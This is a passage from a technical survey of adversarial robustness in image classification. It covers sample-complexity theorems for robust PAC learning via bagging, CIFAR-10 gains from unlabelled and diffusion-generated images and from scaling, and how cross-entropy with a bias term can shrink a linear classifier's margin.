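Suppose the only training example is A. The second and third classifiers are both correct on every allowed version of A, so both have zero robust training error. But if the other image in the data is B, the second classifier has a robust error of 50%, and if it is C, the third one does. The learner can't tell from A alone which classifier to choose.

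The full construction has 3n images, of which the data contain 2n, and each classifier errs near n of the images. After n examples, at least 2n images have not appeared. A proper learner must choose a classifier that errs near n images without knowing which of the unseen images occur in the data. For every proper learner, some choice of data makes its robust error exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro then combine such constructions for every n into a single class that still has VC dimension 1. No number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn this class robustly, although one example is enough to find a classifier with no standard errors on the same data.

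The theorem applies to every rule that selects one classifier from the class, including rules that minimise cross-entropy or any other surrogate loss. Neither a different loss nor more data can therefore solve the problem here. A majority vote of the three classifiers solves it because no two of them err on the same altered image. At least two are right on each image, so the vote has no robust errors.

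Failure at every sample size is possible only when the number of allowed perturbations is unlimited. If each input has at most k of them, Montasser's thesis gives a sample size for robust ERM that grows as d log k, based on a result by Idan Attias and colleagues. Digital images have such a limit. Within a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 levels, so log k is at most 3,072 × log 17, or about 8,700. The sample size guaranteed to be enough for robust ERM is then finite, but thousands of times larger than the one for standard learning.

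### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also found an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Its sample size depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. This dimension is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class that produces every combination of labels as the input point varies.

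For intervals, d* is 2. The intervals [0, 2] and [1, 3] produce all four combinations, since 0.5 lies only in the first, 2.5 only in the second, 1.5 in both and 4 in neither. Three intervals cannot produce all eight combinations, because the combination can change only at their six endpoints, which allows at most seven. In general, d* is less than 2^(d+1), and for some classes it equals 2^(d+1) − 1.

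In the realisable setting, the learner works as follows:

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of the training set whose size is a certain multiple of d.
2. Choose classifiers from the results one at a time by boosting, which gives more weight to perturbed examples that earlier choices got wrong.
3. Stop when a majority of the chosen classifiers is right on every allowed perturbation of every training example.
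4. Reduce the vote to a number of classifiers proportional to d*, while keeping it right on all those perturbations.

About d × d* training examples determine the final vote. If a vote that depends on so few examples is robustly correct on all the others, it will probably be robustly correct on new ones too. This gives a sample size of order d × d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. When d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047, so d × d* can be 20,470, compared with 10 for d alone. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because a training set of 1,000 examples has more than 10²³ subsets of size 10.

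Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on d could be reduced to a linear one.

### Bagging

In August 2026, Montasser answered yes in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. The method is a form of bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains many classifiers on random resamples of the training set and takes their majority vote. In Montasser's version, each round picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs robust ERM on them. After a number of rounds proportional to d*, plus a term for confidence, the majority vote has robust error of order d/n in the realisable setting. A sample of order d/ε is therefore enough.

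The proof relies on the fact that a perturbation can make one classifier err without making the vote err. If we fix one allowed perturbation for each possible input before training, classifying the perturbed inputs is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d, so robust ERM rarely errs on them. A single classifier can still err on some allowed perturbation of most inputs if that perturbation changes with the training sample. But to defeat the vote, an attacker needs one perturbation on which about half of the classifiers err, and Montasser shows that few inputs have one.

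This also removes the log k factor from the guarantee for finite perturbation sets, so the required number of samples no longer depends on the number of allowed versions of an image.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) independently proves the same realisable rate by another method. It also achieves the classical agnostic rate of d/ε², without the additional logarithmic factors in Montasser's result. No learner can improve on these rates for all perturbation sets, because the problem is ordinary learning when the attacker can't change anything.

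### Binomial bagging and its proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri form the subsets by flipping a fair coin for each training example and keeping the example if the coin lands heads. They call the method binomial bagging, since the size of each subset follows a binomial distribution. The exact version runs robust ERM on each of the 2ⁿ subsets and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

The proof uses a leave-one-out test. Remove one training example, build the vote from the remaining n − 1, and check whether it is right on every allowed perturbation of the removed example. Do this for each example in turn, and let q be the number of failures. In the realisable setting, q is at most 60d, however large n is:

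1. For each failure, choose one allowed perturbation on which the vote is wrong. This gives q perturbed inputs, which stay fixed for the rest of the proof.
2. Take one of them. Half of all subsets leave out its original example, and these are the subsets behind the vote that failed. At least half of their classifiers are wrong on the perturbed input, so at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers are wrong on it.
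3. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q inputs. It follows that at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong on q/5 or more of them. If the share were smaller, the average would be below q/4, even if those classifiers were wrong on all q inputs.
4. Record for each classifier which of the q inputs it gets wrong. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different error patterns when q is at least d, where e is 2.718. This is the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
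5. Robust ERM on a subset returns a classifier that is right on every allowed perturbation of every example in it. A classifier that errs on a perturbed input must therefore come from a subset without the original example. Every subset behind the pattern in step 4 lacks the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do.
6. Combining the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q can't be too large.

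The inequality fails whenever q ≥ 60d. For example, when d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

Since the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, a removed example is as good a test as a new one. A vote trained on n − 1 examples therefore has an expected robust error of at most 60d/n. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri build votes from the first t examples for many values of t and take a majority vote of those votes.

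The count does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets, because the proof needs only one bad perturbation for each failure. Step 2 depends on the majority vote. With a single classifier, a removed example could fail because of an error that hardly any other subset produces, and the counting argument would not work.

The agnostic setting needs a different argument, because even the best classifier may make robust errors on examples in its own subset, which breaks step 5. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of votes for +1 as a score instead of rounding it to a label. They average the scores from training sets of different lengths and use a separate third of the data to choose the cutoff between −1 and +1. At a fixed level of confidence, the robust error exceeds the lowest in the class, R*, by at most a constant times

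√(R* × d/n) + d/n

When R* is zero, only the realisable rate d/n remains. When R* is a fixed positive number, the first term dominates for large n, so the error falls more slowly and the sample complexity grows as d/ε².

The same counting argument works for some proper learners. A majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, the median one, so binomial bagging of thresholds always outputs a threshold. The projection number of a class, if it has one, is the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever less than 1/k of the collection dissents. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that for a class with projection number k, a proper learner needs a sample of order (k log k) × d/ε in the realisable setting. The class from 2019 on which every proper learner fails therefore has no finite projection number.

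### How the Gaussian lower bound fits in

These theorems are consistent with the Gaussian result of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust accuracy needs about √d times as many samples as standard accuracy. The Gaussian result compares the two tasks on one family of distributions, which is unusually easy for standard learning. The PAC theorem compares the hardest distribution for standard learning with the hardest one for robust learning, and these may be different distributions.

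For linear classifiers with d coordinates and a fixed target error, the sample sizes grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Distribution | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes with noise proportional to d^(1/4) | 1 | √d |
| Hardest distribution for each task | d | d |

With 10,000 coordinates, the values are 1 and 100 in the first row and 10,000 and 10,000 in the second. The Gaussian requirement of √d is well below the worst-case limit of d, so the two results are consistent.

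Standard learning can need d samples. Suppose there are d possible inputs, where the i-th input has a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. A linear classifier can give these inputs any combination of labels, so knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the others. A learner therefore has to see most of the inputs to label most of them correctly, even without an attacker. According to the new theorem, an attacker can increase the worst-case number of samples by at most a constant factor.

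The gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found on barely separated classes is also consistent with this, because their robust error of order d/n is already the worst-case rate.

An attacker can even make learning easier. Montasser and colleagues give the example of a class that contains every possible classifier on an infinite set of inputs, with an attacker who may replace any input with any other. The class has infinite VC dimension, so standard PAC learning is impossible. Under this attack, only the two classifiers that give every input the same label are worth considering. If one of them has no errors, a single example is enough to identify it. Finding an exact formula for the number of samples needed, given a class and a perturbation set, is still an open problem.

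The PAC theorem therefore shows that robustness doesn't always require more samples, but it leaves open whether more are needed on a particular distribution such as CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy on photographs could require few samples, as it does for the Gaussian classes, while robust accuracy requires far more, so the explanation based on scarce data remains possible.

### The price in computation

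Exact binomial bagging runs robust ERM 2ⁿ times, which is impossible for any realistic training set. A random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote, with a number of runs that depends mainly on d*. Montasser's bagging method needs a number of runs proportional to d*, compared with roughly n^d for the 2019 algorithm. The runs don't depend on one another, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting must run in sequence.

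Montasser also proves that some classes require this many calls to robust ERM. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls fails for some distribution, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. On that distribution, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples it has. In these constructions, the learner's only information about the class comes from the examples and from the classifiers that robust ERM returns.

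In the smallest case, d is 1 and d* is 3. At each input that matters, all the classifiers in the class agree, or all but one do. Suppose that two calls have returned the classifiers f₁ and f₂, neither of which is the perfectly robust one. The class is built so that there is an input u that every classifier except f₁ labels +1, and an input v that every classifier except f₂ labels −1. The labels are then:

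| Classifier | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Any other, including the robust one | +1 | −1 |

Both returned classifiers treat u and v alike, so the learner can't tell which should be +1 without a third classifier. Montasser hides such pairs among so many inputs that the training examples don't reveal the answer. Standard learning has no comparable requirement, and Montasser cites recent proofs that a vote of just three classifiers can reach the optimal rate in that setting.

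Only the worst classes require an exponential number of runs. For linear classifiers, d* equals d, and for feed-forward networks with threshold units, it is at most a power of d. Even so, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 coordinates, so the guarantee would require thousands of training runs.

### Why this does not yet give a better network

These guarantees require too many samples to be informative about networks trained on CIFAR-10. For linear classifiers with 3,072 coordinates, the limit of 60d allows 184,320 leave-one-out failures, but the training set has only 50,000 images. The bound is even weaker for neural networks, because their VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, which is often in the millions. The corresponding bounds for standard accuracy are just as uninformative, yet large networks classify new images well.

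The proofs also assume that robust ERM is solved exactly. In the realisable case, step 5 of the counting argument requires each classifier to be right on every allowed perturbation of every example in its subset. Adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss on the perturbations that PGD finds, so the trained network may still have adversarial examples near its own training images, in which case the counting argument would not apply.

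It is also unclear whether neural networks need a vote. The class that defeats proper learners is artificial, with weak spots placed to mislead them. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any network architecture of practical interest has a similar gap between proper and improper learning. If none does, a single network could in principle do as well as a vote. Keeping each image with probability one half also leaves each network with about 25,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000, which could lower robust accuracy more than the vote raises it.

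Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks as in binomial bagging. They leave open whether this would improve robust accuracy on new images or reduce robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training worsens robust test performance.

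## CIFAR-10 with unlabelled and generated images: does more data help?

Extra training images raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight percentage points in comparisons that change little else. But most of the later gains have come from images that researchers generated from the original 50,000, and these less clearly count as more data.

### Why labels may not be the scarce part

A classifier can err under attack because it was already wrong about the unaltered image, or because a small change alters its answer. Therefore

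robust error ≤ standard error + P[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The last term measures how unstable the classifier's answers are. It doesn't contain the label y, so one can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled images. For the network of Mądry and colleagues with 87% standard and 46% robust accuracy, instability accounts for at least 41 of the 54 percentage points of robust error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) both build training methods on this inequality.

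For example, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues with 10,000 coordinates, one labelled point is enough to train a classifier that is accurate but not robust. This classifier can then label 16 more points, and these pseudo-labels will almost certainly all be correct. Averaging the 16 points then gives over 99.9999% robust accuracy, just as 16 labelled points would.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that pseudo-labels can train a robust classifier even when the classifier that assigns them is poor. They set the noise so that n₀ labelled examples guarantee only a standard error of at most one third. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, these cancel half of the right ones, and the average of the points times their pseudo-labels is θ*/3 plus noise. The factor of 1/3 doesn't matter, because a linear classifier's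 predictions don't depend on the length of its weight vector, and nearly all the noise averages out as unlabelled points accumulate. The proof uses 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled points to reach a robust error of 0.1%, compared with 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled points.

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result, in which one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled points are enough for 1% robust error. Zhai and colleagues find the direction in which the unlabelled points are most spread out, which is close to the line through the two class centres, and use one labelled point to decide which end is +1. This method needs no pseudo-labels, but their proof requires a number of unlabelled points proportional to d instead of √d.

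The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still holds. A learner needs about √d examples for robust accuracy, but only as many labels as for standard accuracy.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the Gaussian argument into a procedure for neural networks, which they call robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
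3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets of images, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

Both classifiers were WRN-28-10s, wide residual networks with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. The ordinary classifier was right on 96.0% of test images, so its pseudo-labels were good. The robust training used TRADES, a loss that adds a penalty for unstable predictions to the cross-entropy on unaltered images.

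Uesato et al. and Zhai et al. mostly worked within CIFAR-10, hiding the labels of part of the training set, which let them compare the same images with and without their true labels. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Study | Network | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Attack | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With true labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
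| Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 40-step PGD, 5 restarts | 54.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Uesato and colleagues | WRN-28-8 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 20-step gradient attack | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Residual network, 10 times wider | 10,000 | 40,000 | 7-step PGD | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |

The attacks differ in strength, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, robust accuracy was 1.4 points lower without the labels. Carmon and colleagues found a similarly small difference on SVHN at a budget of 4/255. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images to the main training set raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

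Zhai and colleagues gained less. One possible reason is that their method treats the network's current predictions as correct while the network is still learning, instead of using fixed pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues tried a related method, which penalises unstable predictions on the unlabelled images without assigning any labels. It reached 56.5%, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training with the same network and images.

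Pseudo-labels help even when many of them are wrong. When Uesato and colleagues replaced half of them with random wrong classes, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points and stayed 8.0 points above the best method that used no unlabelled images. This agrees with the inequality, since training on a wrongly labelled image can still make a network give the same answer throughout a small region.

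The extra images don't produce robustness without adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues also ran ordinary self-training on the same 550,000 images, and the resulting network had 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

### Relevant and irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues took their 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was gathered through web searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it, but most of the other pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, since training on those would have inflated the results, and then kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer still showed something else.

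Whether more data helps can depend on which images are added. Uesato and colleagues selected images from the same collection by search word and by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which had no class for unrelated pictures. They trained 34-layer networks and tested them with a 20-step attack and a stronger attack, MultiTargeted.

| Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
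|---|---|---|---|
| none (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered every measure. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of unrelated images. Carmon and colleagues may have benefited from 500,000 images because they used a stricter filter. The gain from 200,000 extra images was 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 under MultiTargeted. Deeper networks made better use of the same images, and one with 106 layers reached 56.3% under MultiTargeted.

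Carmon and colleagues tested whether the relevance of the unlabelled images matters by replacing some of their 500,000 selected images with random Tiny Images. A small network gained almost nothing when all the images were random, and nearly the full benefit when about 80% were relevant. In the Gaussian model, if only a share α of the unlabelled points carries signal, the required number of points grows as 1/α², so a learner needs four times as many when half of them carry none.

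The extra images need not follow the original distribution exactly. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analysed a generalised Gaussian model in which the class centres of the unlabelled data are shifted. If each shift is smaller than a fixed fraction of the distance between the centres, about ε²√d log d unlabelled points are enough for 1% robust error. They also used Bing to collect 500,000 noisy pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes within hours, and adding these to CIFAR-10 substantially raised robust accuracy.

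### Images generated from the training set

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, cite one large network that had 57.14% robust accuracy when trained without extra images and 65.87% when trained with images from Tiny Images. The 8.7-point gain was measured with AutoAttack, so it does not depend on a weak test. Gowal and colleagues wanted a similar gain without outside data, partly because the creators of Tiny Images had withdrawn the collection over offensive images.

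Ordinary data augmentation, which crops, covers or recolours a training image to make a new one close to it, had done little for adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues instead trained a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, generated new images with it, and gave them pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000. They trained a robust network on the original and generated images together.

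Even very crude generated images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew 100,000 blurry images per class from it. When these images made up a fifth of each training batch, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose by 0.93 points.

Better generators helped more. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares several with the same classifier architecture and reports a gain of 6.29 points with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. Two other generators, BigGAN and VDVAE, gave gains of 1.55 and 1.07 points. Training on a million generated images and no originals also worked better than training on only the 50,000 originals.

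Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model with almost the same training procedure. The newer model's images look no different to the eye from the older model's, but they have a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. With a million images, a WRN-28-10 and the same number of training steps, robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.96%. One million of the newer images helped about as much as 100 million of the older ones, with which Gowal and colleagues had reached 63.38%.

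These gains are hard to reconcile with the explanation based on scarce data. The diffusion model learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so its output can't contain information about cats and ships that those images lack. The generator and the robust classifier together form one learning algorithm with 50,000 training examples. For a network of the same size, this algorithm reached 70.69% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for adversarial training on the originals alone. A lower bound on sample complexity applies to every algorithm, so having only 50,000 images cannot have limited robust accuracy to 57%.

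A weaker version of the explanation remains plausible. Adversarial training seems to need many different images to work well, whether real or generated. The diffusion model's design also adds assumptions about what images look like, and suitable assumptions can likewise replace samples in the Gaussian model.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the internal features that a diffusion model computes while removing noise from an image. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards a classifier for having similar features, even when the classifier's input is perturbed. Without generated images, this term raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% and its standard accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 20 million generated images, it added only 0.55 points of robust accuracy to a WRN-28-10. Changing the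 loss can thus help on a fixed set of images, but here it helped much less than the generated images did.

### Images, network size and compute

Later records came from combining more images with larger networks and longer training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that such a run takes 7,822 floating-point operations per parameter per image processed, counting an image each time it is repeated. An adversarial training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, mainly because each perturbed image takes ten PGD steps to compute.

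The table applies this formula to networks trained with and without generated images. All the accuracies are AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the compute figures are rough.

| Study | Network | Parameters (millions) | Different generated images (millions) | Images processed (millions) | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
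| Earlier network cited by Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 100 | 100 | 210 | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 37 | 1 | 20 | 6 | 63.35% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 37 | 1 | 40 | 11 | 63.96% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 37 | 50 | 80 | 23 | 67.17% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 37 | 20 | 120 | 34 | 67.31% |
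| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 1 | 20 | 42 | 65.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 5 | 40 | 84 | 67.92% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 50 | 100 | 210 | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | about 365 | 300 | 500 | about 1,400 | 73.71% |

The effect of network size is the easiest to isolate. With a million generated images and 20 million images processed during training, moving from the small network to the WRN-70-16 adds 2.2 points. The effect of the number of different images is harder to isolate, because Wang and colleagues trained for longer when they had more of them. Going from 1 million to 50 million images added 3.8 points for the small network with four times the training, and 5.2 points for the large one with five times the training. The small network did slightly better with 20 million images and long training than with 50 million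 and less training, so further variety was of little benefit to it at that stage.

Bartoldson and colleagues separated these effects with more than 200 training runs. They varied the network from 6 million to 316 million parameters, the training set from 5 million to 100 million images, and the FID of the generated images from 35.5 down to 1.65. In nearly all cases a network saw each image only once. They then fitted the formula

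loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The loss is the one used in training, measured on attacked test images. The term A/N^α shrinks as the network grows, and B/D^β shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinitely many images. In their version, B and E also depend on the FID.

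According to the fit, network size and data should grow at nearly the same rate when the generated images are good, so ten times as much compute should be used to train a network about three times as large on about three times as many images. With the worst generator, most of the extra compute should go into a larger network, because additional poor images help little.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network less than a third of the size, with 79 million parameters, on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points higher than the WRN-70-16. Their largest run produced the 73.71% in the table, with 93.68% standard accuracy.

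Architecture has also mattered since then. Huang and colleagues report 71.31% for a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images, and 72.03% after adding their feature term. The highest AutoAttack result in Bunzel's 2026 count of the RobustBench leaderboard is 75.28%, only 1.6 points above the 73.71% reached by Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

### Robust overfitting

Extra images help partly by preventing robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images drops late in adversarial training while the training loss keeps falling and standard accuracy holds steady or improves. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that early stopping alone brought plain adversarial training about level with TRADES.

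Carmon and colleagues' experiments show how much this can distort a comparison. Without unlabelled images, their WRN-28-10 overfitted and ended at 50.8% robust accuracy. With different training settings and early stopping, but still without those images, it reached 54.1%. With 500,000 unlabelled images, it did not overfit and reached 62.5%. Someone who compared only the final networks would credit the images with the full 11.7-point gain, although the different settings and early stopping gave 3.3 points without them.

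Robust overfitting fits the scarce-data explanation, because a network that fits perturbed versions of 50,000 images too closely lacks varied training data. Wang and colleagues found that training on images from the newer diffusion model eliminated it. But robust accuracy kept rising with better images and larger networks after the overfitting was gone, so overfitting accounts for only part of the shortfall.

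### Does more data ever hurt?

In the simple models of Min and colleagues, extra examples can lower the standard accuracy of robust classifiers, but on CIFAR-10, relevant extra images have raised it. Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 went from 84.5% standard accuracy with early stopping to 89.7% with unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues reached 92.4% with the same kind of network and generated images.

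The clearest case of extra data doing harm on CIFAR-10 is the drop that Uesato and colleagues saw with 500,000 loosely filtered images. The simple models don't explain this drop, because in those models extra data can hurt even when it is perfectly relevant.

Generated images may help for reasons besides a low FID. Huang and colleagues note that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this could matter more than realism. Wang and colleagues had favoured easy images when they built their set of one million, generating five million and keeping the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

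### A ceiling below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people later classified the originals.

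The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and each did at least 21% worse on them than on the originals. If they had also classified all the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image was valid if at least two of the four participants named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. Some invalid images had become ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class.

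The assumption that no allowed change alters what a picture shows therefore seems to fail for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images when a strong network is attacked with a budget of 8/255. A classifier that agreed with people on those images would be marked wrong, whatever its loss or training set. Excluding these images raises the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

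These estimates are rough because they rest on three people and very small pictures. The attack searched for changes that fool the network, so changes designed to fool people might lower the human figure further. Attacking a different network would produce different images, and some of the 727 might then stay recognisable.

The current record is still about 15 points below the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing this gap with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. That is nearly a billion times the compute used for their 73.71% network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

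## A linear classifier on offset data: how cross-entropy can lose margin

Linear classifiers are a good test of the explanation that the loss is at fault, because theorists can prove which boundary cross-entropy training converges to. If the classifier has a trained bias term, that boundary can lie much closer to the data than necessary.

### What gradient descent converges to

For a linear classifier with score w·x and labels y = +1 and −1, the cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up such a w always lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. The classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, and many directions separate the data.

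Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small fixed step size picks out one of these directions, whatever the starting weights. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector for which y w·x is at least 1 on every training example, and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. If the smallest value of y w·x is 1, the nearest training example lies at an l-2 distance of 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. The shortest vector therefore gives the largest margin. It is also the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), an older method that maximises the margin directly. The cross-entropy loss contains no term for the margin or for the length of w, so the preference comes from the way gradient descent minimises it. Theorists call such a preference an implicit bias.

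The exponential in the loss explains the result. At each step, gradient descent adds every training example to the weights, multiplied by its label and by a factor that, for correctly classified examples, is roughly proportional to exp(−y w·x). If two examples have scores y w·x of 10 and 12, the first counts about 7 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the first counts about 55 times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the direction of w is a combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin boundary.

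The direction of w converges very slowly. Its error falls only in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Training usually stops long before the limit, and *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) studies the first steps.

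The limit depends on the tail of the loss, meaning how fast the loss falls for large scores. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that many losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the score lead to the same maximum-margin direction. Losses with heavier tails do not. The training algorithm matters too. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, the optimiser Adam separated the data but had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

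Even when the theorem applies, it covers only the smallest margin in the training set, so the average margin can shrink, as it did for Wu and Yu on MNIST. The theorem is also limited to the l-2 norm. Against an l-infinity attacker, the distance to the boundary is 1/‖w‖₁, and the vector with the smallest l-2 norm need not have the smallest l-1 norm.

### The cost of a bias term

So far the boundary has had to pass through the origin. Classifiers normally add a bias b, which makes the score w·x + b and lets the boundary lie anywhere. If we treat b as the weight of an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every example, the theorem holds in this larger space. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) analyses classifiers with a bias in the same way.

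But the margin is measured differently in the larger space. Among all w and b for which y(w·x + b) is at least 1 on every example, gradient descent finds the pair with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas an SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone. Soudry and colleagues point out that the two solutions differ.

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, worked out how much margin the penalty on b can cost. Suppose that there are directions along which all the training points, from both classes, have the same coordinate. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be unit vectors along these directions, at right angles to one another, and let Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on be the shared coordinates. Let γ be the best possible margin, and scale w and b so that the smallest gap in w·x between a positive and a negative point is 2. Then

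margin from cross-entropy ≤ 1 / √( 1/γ² + b²(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …) )

The proof has five steps, with p for a positive training point and q for a negative one:

1. The solution combines training points. There are non-negative numbers μ and ν, one for each point, such that w is the sum of all the μp minus the sum of all the νq. Since the extra coordinate is 1 everywhere, b is the sum of the μ minus the sum of the ν.
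2. Every point has coordinate Δₖ along rₖ. The component of w in that direction is therefore Δₖ times the sum of the μ minus the sum of the ν, which is bΔₖ.
3. Remove these components from w and call the remainder u. The difference p − q has no component along any rₖ, so u·(p − q) equals w·(p − q), which is at least 2 for every pair.
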